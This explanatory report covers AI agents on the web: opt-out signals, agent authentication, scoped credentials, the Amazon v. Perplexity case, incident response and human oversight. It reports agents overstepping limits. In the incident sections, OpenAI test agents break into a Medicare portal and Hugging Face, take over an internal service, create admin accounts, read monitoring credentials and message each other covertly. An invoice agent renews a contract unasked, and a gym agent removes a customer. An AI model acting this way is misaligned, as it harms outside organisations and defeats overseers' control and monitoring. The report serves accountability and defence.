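With this signal, a site states how companies may use its content but doesn't ask crawlers to stay away. Existing rules don't count as the signal, even a rule addressed to all crawlers, so a site that does nothing has expressed no preference. TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* notes that the signal also doesn't apply to text companies have already collected.

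Anthropic has started work on the signal, and OpenAI promises to support it in the coming months. Microsoft plans to start on 1 February 2027 and Google sometime that year. Google will treat the opt-out as a refusal of Google-Extended, which also controls whether the Gemini app can use a site's pages in its answers. A site owner who objects only to training could therefore lose visitors from Gemini.

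Kelley's proposal is an individual draft that the IETF hasn't endorsed. In Digiday's *WTF is the AI training opt-out policy token?*, Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers, accuses the companies of using their combined influence to impose an unreviewed standard that falls short of what publishers need. The companies can reply that the working group had gone a long time without agreeing, and that a site can now expect one rule to reach several of the largest AI developers.

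### Should agents have to identify themselves?

Web Bot Auth is voluntary, but a site could refuse any automated visitor that doesn't sign its requests. Sites have good reasons to do so. In mid-2025, Google's search crawler loaded about 14 pages for every visitor it sent to a site, according to Cloudflare data in *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026). The ratio was 1,700 to one for OpenAI's crawler and 73,000 to one for Anthropic's. The site pays to serve those pages, and heavy crawling has taken some sites offline.

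If crawlers and agents had reliable identities, a site could slow down only the operators causing problems, and it would know whom to contact when an agent misbehaved. The alternatives are cruder. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to stop bots, annoy people and have become easy for AI to solve. Blocking all crawlers also shuts out useful ones. *Robots.txt Is Having a Moment* (Hingle and Knodel, 2025) describes how publishers worried about AI training have blocked Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive that researchers use to study censorship and phishing. A site that could verify an archive's identity could make an exception for it.

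Small operators might benefit as well, because publishing a key is cheaper than buying a dedicated block of IP addresses, and anyone with a website can do it without asking permission.

But a site that can recognise a company's agent can also exclude it for commercial reasons. A shop with its own assistant could refuse all others, and customers could then no longer choose which software to use with their own accounts. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity concerns an agent that customers use in this way. A new company would need sites to accept its agent as well as recognise it, and many sites leave that decision to a few networks. When Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its verified list, one company's decision affected Perplexity's access to a large part of the web.

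Mandatory identification could also make it harder to read the web anonymously. Meunier and Major advise against keys tied to individual people and say the protocol is the wrong choice for an agent meant to stay anonymous. Millions of users share a large company's key, so it doesn't reveal which of them is visiting a site. But someone who runs a private agent on their own computer may be the only person using its key, so sites could use the key to link that person's visits.

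The requirement would also do little against dishonest operators, who could leave out the signature and imitate Chrome. A site could block them all only by refusing every unsigned request, which would also block ordinary people, whose browsers don't sign requests. So the site would still need behavioural detection to find the agents among its unsigned visitors.

Requiring identification is easier to justify when an agent logs in or buys something, because people already identify themselves then. For public pages, a site can limit requests from each address without knowing who sent them, although a crawler can evade the limit by spreading its requests over many addresses.

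## On whose authority does an agent act?

A valid login shows a website or company system that the sender holds someone's password or open session, but not that this person wanted the particular action. This mattered less when the person who logged in also took each action. An agent chooses its own steps after someone else has logged in, so it can use a valid login to do something nobody requested.

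OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, gives the example of an agent that processes invoices. The agent notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that work can continue. The company might allow payments to this vendor, and the amount might be within the agent's limit. But a renewal means signing a contract, and nobody gave the agent the job of signing contracts.

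This is an overeager action because no attacker is involved. According to OpenAI, an employee would recognise the renewal as a new commitment and refer it to someone else, while conventional payment software would stop because the renewal fits none of its rules. The agent is flexible enough to work out that renewing would help, but may not recognise that the decision belongs to someone else. A spending limit doesn't prevent this, because a small payment can create a large obligation. OpenAI therefore recommends limiting the agent's authority to its task and requiring separate approval for new commitments.

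OpenAI's guide holds whoever deployed the agent responsible for the outcome. OpenAI has an interest in that position because it sells agents to the companies that deploy them. It does accept that a provider must protect any customer credentials it stores, while the customer must decide how much access to grant.

### Three ways to give an agent access

An agent can work in the user's logged-in session, have its own standing account, or receive a short-lived credential for each task. The choice affects how much damage an attacker can do and how easily the company can investigate and stop the attack.

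| Arrangement | What an attacker who controls the agent gains | What the log shows | What revocation stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own session | Anything the user can do on any site where the agent can use an open session | The user's activity, often with no sign of an agent | The user's access as well as the agent's, until the user logs in again |
| A standing account | Anything the account can reach, for any task, as long as the account is active | The agent's account, but not necessarily who gave it the task | All the agent's work, for everyone who uses it |
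| A short-lived credential for one task | What the task permits, until the credential expires | The user, the agent and the task | That task, once other services stop accepting credentials they already hold |

Browser agents often use the person's logged-in session because it works on almost any website without the site's cooperation. The Comet attack showed the danger, since the agent could open the user's mailbox as easily as the user could. Sharing a session also makes the site's log poor evidence of who acted. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* reports that Meta told users of Muse, its AI assistant, that the agent's browsing "will appear as your activity". If Muse bought the wrong item, the shop's records might look the same as if the customer had chosen it.

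Giving an agent its own standing account separates its actions from those of employees. But an account that serves many tasks needs the permissions for all of them. It can also turn the agent into a confused deputy. For example, an employee who isn't allowed to see salaries could ask an agent whose account has access to them. OpenAI advises against giving agents long-lived or shared credentials, such as passwords and API keys.

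A credential that expires after five minutes gives a thief at most five minutes to use a stolen copy, rather than up to a year with a year-long key. An attacker who controls the agent itself is harder to stop, because the agent can keep requesting new credentials while the task continues, though those credentials would still cover only the task. This arrangement requires the company to run a service that issues the credentials, and every system the agent uses must be able to check them.

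### From a request to a payment

OpenAI outlines how a company could issue such credentials through token exchange, in which software trades one credential for a narrower one. Suppose Maria, who works in accounts, asks the invoice agent to pay the eleven approved invoices from March. The exchange could work as follows:

1. Maria logs in through the company's single sign-on system, which establishes who she is.
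2. The agent's runtime, the running software that does the work, proves its identity with a separate machine credential. The agent doesn't borrow an employee's identity.
3. An authorisation service issues a task token tied to Maria, this runtime and the permitted purpose.
4. When the agent is ready to pay an invoice, the harness exchanges the task token for a credential that only the payment service accepts.
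5. The payment service checks the credential and the payment before it sends any money.

For one invoice, the narrower credential might contain this information, shown here in plain language:

```
Requested by:    maria@company.example
Carried out by:  invoice-agent, runtime 7
Task:            pay approved invoices, March
Accepted by:     payments.company.example
Permits:         pay invoice 1042, up to €600
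Expires:         5 minutes after issue
```

The payment service confirms that the company's authorisation service issued the credential, that the credential is still valid, and that the payment matches invoice 1042. It should also apply its own rules, such as requiring the account number to match the supplier's record. If an attacker had altered the account number on the invoice, the credential would still be valid, and only that check would stop the payment.

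The subscription renewal would fail at the fourth step. None of the agent's credentials covers it, so the harness would have to request a new one. Because the renewal isn't among the March invoices, the authorisation service would refuse the request or refer it to someone who can sign contracts. If Maria can't sign contracts, her approval shouldn't be enough.

This works only if the task token is specific. If its scope were "pay known suppliers up to €600", the renewal might pass every check. An accounts department can set a more precise scope because it already keeps a list of approved invoices, but there is no such list for a request like "sort out my trip".

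OpenAI also recommends keeping credentials out of the model's context. A credential manager can store them and issue short-lived access tokens, so that an injected instruction can't make the model reveal a password or key. The instruction could still make the agent misuse the access the credential provides.

### When one agent hands work to another

An agent often delegates part of its task. The invoice agent might ask a helper to read the eleven scanned invoices. The helper needs access to those files, but not the ability to make payments. If an attacker used a hostile invoice to take over a helper with only this access, they could read the eleven files and return false information to the main agent, but couldn't pay anyone directly.

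The helper's authority should therefore be no greater than its part of the task requires, and never greater than the main agent's. Suppose the main agent has a set of permissions *P*, an expiry time *T* and a budget *B*. If it starts *n* helpers, each helper *i* should satisfy the first two conditions below, and all the helpers together should satisfy the third:

- Permissions: *Pᵢ* ⊆ *P*, so a helper can do nothing the main agent couldn't do
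- Time: *Tᵢ* ≤ *T*, so a helper's authority ends no later than the main agent's
- Money: *B₁* + *B₂* + … + *Bₙ* ≤ *B*, less anything the main agent has already spent

The budget condition is easy to break. If the main agent has €2,000 and gives five helpers €500 each, every helper is within the original limit, but together they can spend €2,500. Checking the remaining budget before each payment may not prevent overspending. If €500 is left and two helpers check at the same moment, both may find enough money and spend €500 each.

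*Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol to address this timing problem. The protocol reserves the amount in one indivisible step, so that two payments can't draw on the same money, and then issues a single-use credential. It limits both single transactions and running totals, and it looks up an agent's authority in the same company record that governs human delegates.

Every credential in the chain should still identify Maria and the original task. Otherwise the credentials may show the payment service only that one program acted for another, and an investigator would have to reconstruct who started the work. If the company withdraws the main agent's authority, it also has to withdraw the helpers'. OpenAI advises checking that delegated work has stopped, since ending a task doesn't cancel a token that another service already holds.

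A helper agent with valid credentials and limited permissions could still carry out the wrong task, because the main agent may describe the work badly or pass on an instruction it read in a hostile document. Claude Code's auto mode addresses part of this problem by comparing the handed-over task with the user's original request.

### Delegation between organisations

The invoice agent and the payment service belong to one company, which can choose its own credential format. The travel assistant has to deal with an airline that may know nothing about the assistant's developer, so the assistant and the airline need a shared way to express and verify delegation.

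*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) sets out what the airline should be able to verify:

- It is dealing with an AI agent.
- The agent is acting for a specific human user.
- The user has given the agent permission for specific actions.

A signed request like the one described in the previous section helps with the first item but provides no evidence about the user or the booking. The user's session identifies their account without showing what they allowed the agent to do.

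*Provable Authority* argues that delegating to an agent need not differ much from existing practice. People already authorise calendar applications to read their appointments, and the calendar service can check that permission. Agents need more care because they are more capable and choose more of their own actions. According to the paper, recent proposals would add agent-specific credentials to OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, two widely used standards for granting access and confirming identity online.

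Standards for AI agents are still at an early stage. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, by Kasselman and colleagues, is an IETF draft that OpenAI described in August 2026 as an individual work in progress and not an IETF standard. Anyone can submit an individual draft, so its publication doesn't show that the IETF agrees with the proposal. NIST, the US standards agency, has an AI Agent Standards Initiative, but the related security document that OpenAI cites is an analysis of responses to a request for information, not a specification to implement.

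A company can still build token exchange for its own systems, as in Maria's case. But a general assistant can't assume that every airline, hotel and bank will accept its credentials, so it will often have to fall back on the user's session.

### Signed payment mandates

Several companies have introduced protocols for payments. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), the user authorises a payment by signing a mandate. *Provable Authority* explains that AP2 ties the mandate to the transaction with a hash, a short code calculated from the transaction's contents. If the traveller signed a mandate for a €310 ticket and someone changed the price to €390, the hash would no longer match.

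The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, standardises how agents check out, while Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a merchant authenticate an agent. A merchant that has authenticated an agent still needs evidence that the customer approved the payment.

A genuine mandate can also be used more than once, for example if two copies of an agent present it before the merchant or payment service has recorded it as used. *Provable Authority* describes work by Lan and colleagues that adds a single-use check to AP2 and ties each mandate to the circumstances in which the agent uses it. Neither addition would help a user who signed a mandate for the wrong week without reading it.

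### Amazon v. Perplexity

These methods establish what a user has authorised, but a website's operator may object even when the user's permission is clear. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, Amazon raised this objection to the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser, which could search for products and buy them through a customer's Amazon account.

According to National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products weren't allowed in its store. In a cease-and-desist letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of deliberately evading its attempts to identify the agent and of putting customers' data at risk. Amazon sued in November, alleging in a passage of the complaint quoted by Educated Guesswork that Perplexity presented the agent's activity as coming from Google Chrome, so that it looked like a human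 customer's.

Perplexity replied that users' login details stayed on their own devices. It also said that Amazon was "more interested in serving you ads" than in making shopping easier (Insurance Journal, 2025). Amazon was developing its own shopping assistants, so it had commercial reasons to control which agents used its store, but its complaint about identification could still be valid.

The suit relied on the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California statute. *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, says that under the federal law Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, or beyond its authorisation, and obtained information. Amazon also had to show that the access caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

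On 9 March 2026, a federal district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. The court found that Amazon would probably win because Amazon itself hadn't authorised Perplexity's access, even if its customers had. But the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, put the order on hold before it was due to take effect on 17 March, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports. The hold lasted throughout the appeal.

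### Why the route of the traffic mattered

The appeal judges had to decide who had accessed Amazon's computers. At the hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's systems. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he added, according to Stockopedia.

On 4 August, the court rejected that picture and lifted the injunction. Its reasoning depended on how Comet's assistant works:

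1. The user asks the assistant to find or buy something on Amazon.
2. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send instructions back to the user's computer.
4. The user's browser communicates with Amazon.

On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The judges interpreted "access" as entering a computer system. The CFAA applies to "whoever" does this, which they took to mean a person or an organisation. They called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers using the assistant.

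The district court had relied on an earlier Ninth Circuit case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises that case as holding that a platform may revoke a third party's access even if users willingly shared their login details. The August decision left that rule in place but found the facts of the new case materially different.

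| | *Facebook v. Power Ventures* | *Amazon v. Perplexity* |
|---|---|---|
| Did users agree? | Yes, they shared their login details | Yes, they directed the assistant |
| Did the platform object? | Yes, with a cease-and-desist letter | Yes, with a cease-and-desist letter |
| How did traffic reach the platform? | The company's own systems caused messages to be sent directly on Facebook | Through the user's computer |
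| Who accessed the platform? | The company | The user, on the evidence so far |

The route of an agent's traffic only partly shows who controls the agent. Perplexity's servers provided the navigation instructions, and a user who requested a purchase may not have known which pages the browser would open. One can reasonably argue that a company steering a browser remotely has as much influence as one sending the requests itself. But the CFAA also carries criminal penalties, and the judges worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to prosecution. They invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts interpret unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour.

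The decision may also give developers a reason to run agents on users' computers. Cooley warns that agents carry more legal risk if they don't route traffic through the user's machine. But Google runs its cloud Gemini agent in a separate virtual machine partly to keep attackers away from the user's files, so a design that reduces a security risk could also increase the developer's legal exposure.

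The judges also found Amazon's evidence of irreparable harm weak and its cybersecurity concerns unconvincing. They were deciding whether Amazon had justified an urgent order, so their view doesn't conflict with the demonstrations in which Brave and Zenity took control of Comet. The finding that a user accessed Amazon also doesn't show that the user authorised every purchase. If a malicious review led the assistant to order something the user hadn't requested, the traffic would take the same route as it would for an authorised order.

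### What the court left open

The court limited its decision to "access" under the two computer-access laws and to the facts before it. According to Cooley, an AI company might still be liable if it had more control over its agent, if the agent acted more autonomously, or if the company's servers contacted the website directly. For example, a court might hesitate to treat a customer as the one acting if an agent decides by itself what to buy and when. The court did not specify how much autonomy would be too much.

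Contract claims also remain open, since a footnote in the opinion says the outcome doesn't prevent Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service for users. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and commented on McCarthy's article, notes that this could leave customers legally exposed. He sees a difficult trade-off because websites need some power to exclude hostile traffic, but they tend to claim more control than they need, and people can't be expected to research whether they're allowed to visit each site.

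On 20 September 2026, Amazon began showing customers who sent Muse to shop on its site a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating the conditions they had accepted. Search Engine Journal points out that these conditions bind the shopper, although all of Amazon's complaints were about Meta. Amazon objected that Meta hadn't told it about Muse's access, and that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to capture and store customers' credentials.

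According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords and can use information in secure storage without seeing it. Both companies' statements may be true, since Meta could store a password without showing it to the model. That would protect the password from an injected instruction, but it wouldn't give Amazon a way to tell the agent from the customer.

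On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal in its case against Perplexity, according to Yona's *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers*. The court left the August decision in place on 10 September, which MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) describes as a rejection of Amazon's latest attempt to block the agent. Amazon then filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted.

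*Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that, at a hearing on 20 November, the district judge indicated that at least one claim, about the activity of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable. By 1 December, the judge had dismissed part of the amended suit but allowed Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026). Amazon must still prove those claims. If the evidence shows that Perplexity's servers contacted Amazon directly on any device, Perplexity could no longer rely on the fact that helped it most in August.

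## How quickly are an agent's unauthorised actions noticed and stopped?

If nobody approves each action, some unauthorised ones will run, and the harm they do depends partly on how soon someone notices. Four intervals describe the response:

- Detection: from the action until someone recognises it as unauthorised.
- Containment: from detection until the agent can do nothing further.
- Notification: from detection until the people or organisations affected know.
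- Repair: from notification until they have fixed the weakness and undone the damage.

Once a company detects an agent's unauthorised action, it can contain the agent and notify the victims at the same time. Unless the victims find the problem themselves, they can't start repairs until someone tells them. The total time from action to repair is then the time taken to detect the action, notify the victims and make the repairs, and faster containment doesn't shorten it.

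### Three incidents at OpenAI

Public records give most of these dates for three incidents in June and July 2026, all during OpenAI's internal tests. The dates for two come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face attack. The third involved a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

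| Unauthorised action | Assumption that failed | Who noticed first | Containment | Notification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 June: an agent opened non-public files on the Medicare portal | The public interface gives access only to published statistics | OpenAI, around 11 August | The run had presumably ended long before | 10 September |
| 26 June: agents took over a package service inside OpenAI | An ordinary credential can't confer administrator rights | OpenAI's monitoring tool, 27 June; staff recognised the takeover on 5 July | 5 July | 6 July, to JFrog, the service's developer |
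| 11–13 July: agents broke into Hugging Face | The test environment has no route to the open internet | Hugging Face, by 16 July | OpenAI's shutdown, in stages from 19 to 29 July | 20 July |

In the Medicare case, OpenAI took 54 days to detect the breach and another 30 to report it by email. The agent had been researching public medical spending, and neither OpenAI's systems nor the Australian government's raised an alarm. OpenAI found the breach in August during a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed it. The widely quoted total of 84 days runs from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email, but the elapsed time was just under 83 days.

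The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the incident may have affected three other Australian public bodies, though nobody had confirmed this in September.

OpenAI's warning arrived at 2.42 am on 10 September, at an email address where the public can report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, began dealing with it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email. A company that counts a victim as notified once it sends a message will therefore record a shorter delay than the victim experienced.

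ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it spent the 30 days "validating and investigating the facts". Yet OpenAI had told JFrog about the flaw in the package service within a day of recognising the takeover, and it contacted Hugging Face on the day it found evidence of a link. The comparison is a little unfair, because Hugging Face was already investigating and could confirm the match immediately. But OpenAI could have sent Services Australia a provisional warning while it checked the details.

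### Alerts that did not stop the agents

The Hugging Face attack had a long history inside OpenAI. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the package service to exchange messages. On 27 June, the monitoring tool reported suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

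Late on 4 July, the package service failed under the load from agents. The next day, responders found the takeover, shut the service down and revoked the agents' credentials. But the incident response leaders didn't yet understand the significance of the messages between agents. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again on 8 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. The monitoring tool had worked on 27 June, but OpenAI had no rule requiring someone to stop the run when its agents did something unplanned.

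The activity may also have been hard to recognise as an attack. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was somewhat cautiously mapping what it could do (Fortune, 2026). A monitor designed to spot sabotage could miss that behaviour. Hugging Face still detected the activity within five days, but by then agents had run code on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

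On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible.

The alert that led to this discovery came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and concerned activity on OpenAI's own research cluster. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself, and gained full control of one of the cluster's machines. Detection was quick compared with the other cases, but much of the damage happened before responders contained the activity.

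OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a system flagging worrying behaviour. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Under these limits, staff would have paused the runs on 19 July by about 13:00, before the agents read the secrets. OpenAI is also building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers, and now monitors models' written reasoning in more of its training and testing.

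OpenAI claims that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI was judging its own system and already knew what to look for. An alert in July would also have needed a better response than the one in June. OpenAI's report gives targets for the new process but no results from using it.

Other developers have had incidents too. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests dating back to April, and Google confirmed in September a breach that had occurred in May. Public disclosure came roughly three to four months after the earliest action in each case, but these dates don't show how much of that time passed before the company noticed.

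### Why these cases don't give a rate

We cannot calculate how often agents take unauthorised actions in ordinary work, because neither the number of incidents nor the number of comparable runs is available.

The tests differed from normal use in ways that made an incident more likely. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what its models could do. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype trained for persistence, and some of its tasks were impossible to complete as intended. The agents also shared what they found, so a break-in involving hundreds of them is closer to a single event than to hundreds of independent ones.

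In preliminary experiments, when OpenAI gave models the instructions and harness that Codex customers use, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its previous level. Ordinary use could still produce many incidents if there are enough runs. As a hypothetical example, if incidents were 100 times rarer per run but there were 1,000 times as many runs, there would be ten times as many incidents. The experiments also used the same cybersecurity evaluation, so they are weak evidence about how agents behave when booking flights or paying invoices.

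The Medicare case is closer to everyday work because the agent had a research question that any member of the public might ask. The agent also lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. OpenAI found the incident only by searching old records, so the number of known incidents also depends on how hard each company has looked.

### What a log has to connect

An investigator who finds an unexpected payment or a strange file has to work backwards from the effect to a task, an agent and a person. OpenAI's guide for companies lists the minimum information to keep for this. Applied to the invoice agent that Maria set to work, one entry might look like this:

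```
Requested by:   maria@company.example
Agent:          invoice-agent, runtime 7
Task:           pay approved invoices, March
Action:         pay invoice 1042, €580
Destination:    payments.company.example
Decision:       allowed; invoice on approved list
Result:         transfer 88213 completed
```

Without the task, the entry couldn't show whether Maria had asked for this payment or the agent had decided to make it. The decision line records which rule or approval let the payment through, so the company knows what to correct if the payment shouldn't have been allowed. The result shows whether the payment was completed or blocked, and the transfer number lets an investigator find it in the bank's records.

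No single system records everything needed to investigate an unauthorised action. The gateway that controls access can record which action the agent attempted and under what authority. Software on the machine can record the state of the agent's environment at the time, and the harness can often show what the agent was trying to achieve. The records need a shared identifier, such as a task number, or the investigator has to match them by time and guess.

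Shared credentials make actions harder to trace. OpenAI had given many of its research agents the same credential for the package service, so a log entry under it couldn't by itself identify the run responsible. The 956 secrets illustrate another danger, which is that an agent that obtains the monitoring tool's credentials might be able to interfere with the evidence. A company should therefore send its logs to a system that the agent can't change, even if the agent has administrator rights on its own machine.

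Linking an action to an agent is harder when two organisations are involved. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations on 20 July by comparing records, and neither could have done so from its own logs alone. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found among its agents' files, and OpenAI's server name and one outside account appeared in both investigations.

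Recording everything also creates a risk, because prompts and documents may contain customers' private data, which could then be stolen from the logs. OpenAI's guide recommends keeping the references and decisions that investigators need, while removing or shortening sensitive content.

### Suspending an agent

Stopping an agent's process and withdrawing its authority are separate operations, and a company needs to do both. Suppose Maria's company discovers at 10:00 that the invoice agent is paying the wrong supplier, and presses the button that ends its task. Several things could carry on:

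| What may continue | Example | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Access tokens | A payment credential issued at 09:58 works until 10:03 | The payment service rejects it, or it expires |
| Sub-agents | A helper is still reading invoices and returning account numbers | The company ends the helper and revokes its credentials |
| Queued work | The bank holds a transfer scheduled for midnight | Someone cancels the transfer at the bank |
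| Lasting changes | The agent has created a new user account or an automatic payment rule | Someone finds it and removes it |

Containment takes as long as the slowest of these. Short-lived credentials limit the first to five minutes, but the transfer would still leave the bank 14 hours after the suspension.

OpenAI's response in July shows that the access agents gain can outlast a run. Besides stopping the evaluations, responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disable 311 storage areas that they had used for messages. On 19 July, agents in a separate run had regained administrator access using material left behind by earlier runs. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using that family of models was shut down, but they later found one more version of the model and shut it down on 29 July. A company needs an up-to-date list of its running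 agents so that it can suspend them all.

The guide recommends revoking the narrowest authority affected, so that other work can continue. In Maria's case, this might mean stopping the agent from making payments while letting it read invoices. But a narrow suspension is only safe if the company knows what the agent has touched. In July, OpenAI didn't know, and it blocked the whole evaluation and temporarily cut off outgoing network access for every workload in that environment. Better logs would allow a smaller shutdown. OpenAI also advises companies to rehearse for incidents, including an attempted transfer of sensitive data, before giving agents broad autonomy. A rehearsal would be an easy way to find a forgotten queue.

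### Who has to be told, and when

For now, AI companies largely decide for themselves when to report such incidents. On 16 September, six days after its email to Services Australia, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, with six cases. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* notes that the Medicare breach didn't appear to be among them. Under the framework, cases that affect an outside party go on a "Slow Track", with an initial notice to follow as soon as possible. Delaying public disclosure is reasonable because details of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers, but this doesn't justify a delay in telling the organisation that has to repair it.

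Australian prime minister Albanese said OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had acknowledged that the company's protocols weren't good enough. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents, according to Okaz's *أستراليا تفرض رقابة مشددة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بعد اختراق حكومي*.

On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review prompted by the breach. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review recommended that officials consider reporting deadlines but didn't set any. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027, and Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government wants a dedicated regulator and significant penalties.

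The effect of a reporting deadline would depend on when it started. If the law had required OpenAI to report within three days of discovering the Medicare breach, Services Australia would have heard in mid-August, about 57 days after the event instead of 84. But a deadline that starts at discovery would not shorten the 54 days before discovery, and it could discourage companies from searching their old records. To shorten that period, the law would also have to require companies to monitor their agents and keep searchable logs.

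## How should oversight be divided between people and machines?

The 2026 Singapore Consensus is an agreed set of priorities for AI safety research, with more than 100 contributors from AI companies, government institutes, universities and civil society in 13 countries. The tenth principle in its companion report on agents calls for human decisions at defined points, set by an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, because agents now carry out such long chains of actions that people can't approve every one. If the agent proves reliable, the approval requirements can be relaxed, an approach called graduated autonomy.

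Under this principle, developers build a way for an agent to pause and ask, and the company that deploys the agent decides when it must use it. If the agent delegates work to helpers, whoever runs the coordinating software is responsible for oversight along the whole chain.

A task that seems low-risk and non-sensitive can still include a step that can't be reversed. On 10 August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and had removed another customer from a waiting list. The next day, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), which advises the public on cyber security, noted that the agent couldn't reverse this action. It advised people to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but booking a gym class seems to meet that standard. The harm came from a step that the user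 hadn't requested and probably didn't foresee, so a company would have to assess each step.

### Before, during and after the action

A person can review an agent's work at several stages, and each suits a different kind of task.

| Form of review | Suitable task | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before the action | Signing a contract renewal | Work stops until someone answers |
| During the action | Reorganising an email account | Someone has to keep watching and react in time |
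| After the action | Editing a report in a folder that keeps old versions | The harm may already have happened |
| In batches | Sorting 60 expense claims into categories | Reviewers may skim a long list |
| With help from a model | Searching a day's log for unusual web requests | The person may never see what the model missed |

OpenAI's Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks.

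People can review an agent's work in advance by setting limits for a whole task instead of approving each command. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director authorises the employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total transfer. Secure hardware then blocks anything outside those limits. The director makes one decision a month about figures they understand, although the agent could still pay a wrong salary within those limits.

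Reviewing an agent's action afterwards works only if someone can reverse it. Google Cloud has proposed "undo stacks", which group an agent's actions so that a company can reverse them together. They would help with a mistaken database change, but not with an email that the recipient has already read.

Reviewing cases in batches makes them easier to compare. A €900 taxi fare stands out among 59 fares of about €30, but might look plausible on its own. For larger volumes, a model can select the cases a person should see, but the person then depends on the model's judgement. The Singapore Consensus warns that AI developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so people may struggle to verify that oversight.

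### What official texts require of the reviewer

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the person in charge must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The requirement covers only high-risk systems, so it would not usually apply to a personal travel assistant.

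Stopping an agent safely may require more than a stop button. If someone halts the travel assistant after it has paid but before the airline has issued the ticket, the traveller has lost money and still has no flight. A safe stop might mean finishing the booking or cancelling the payment.

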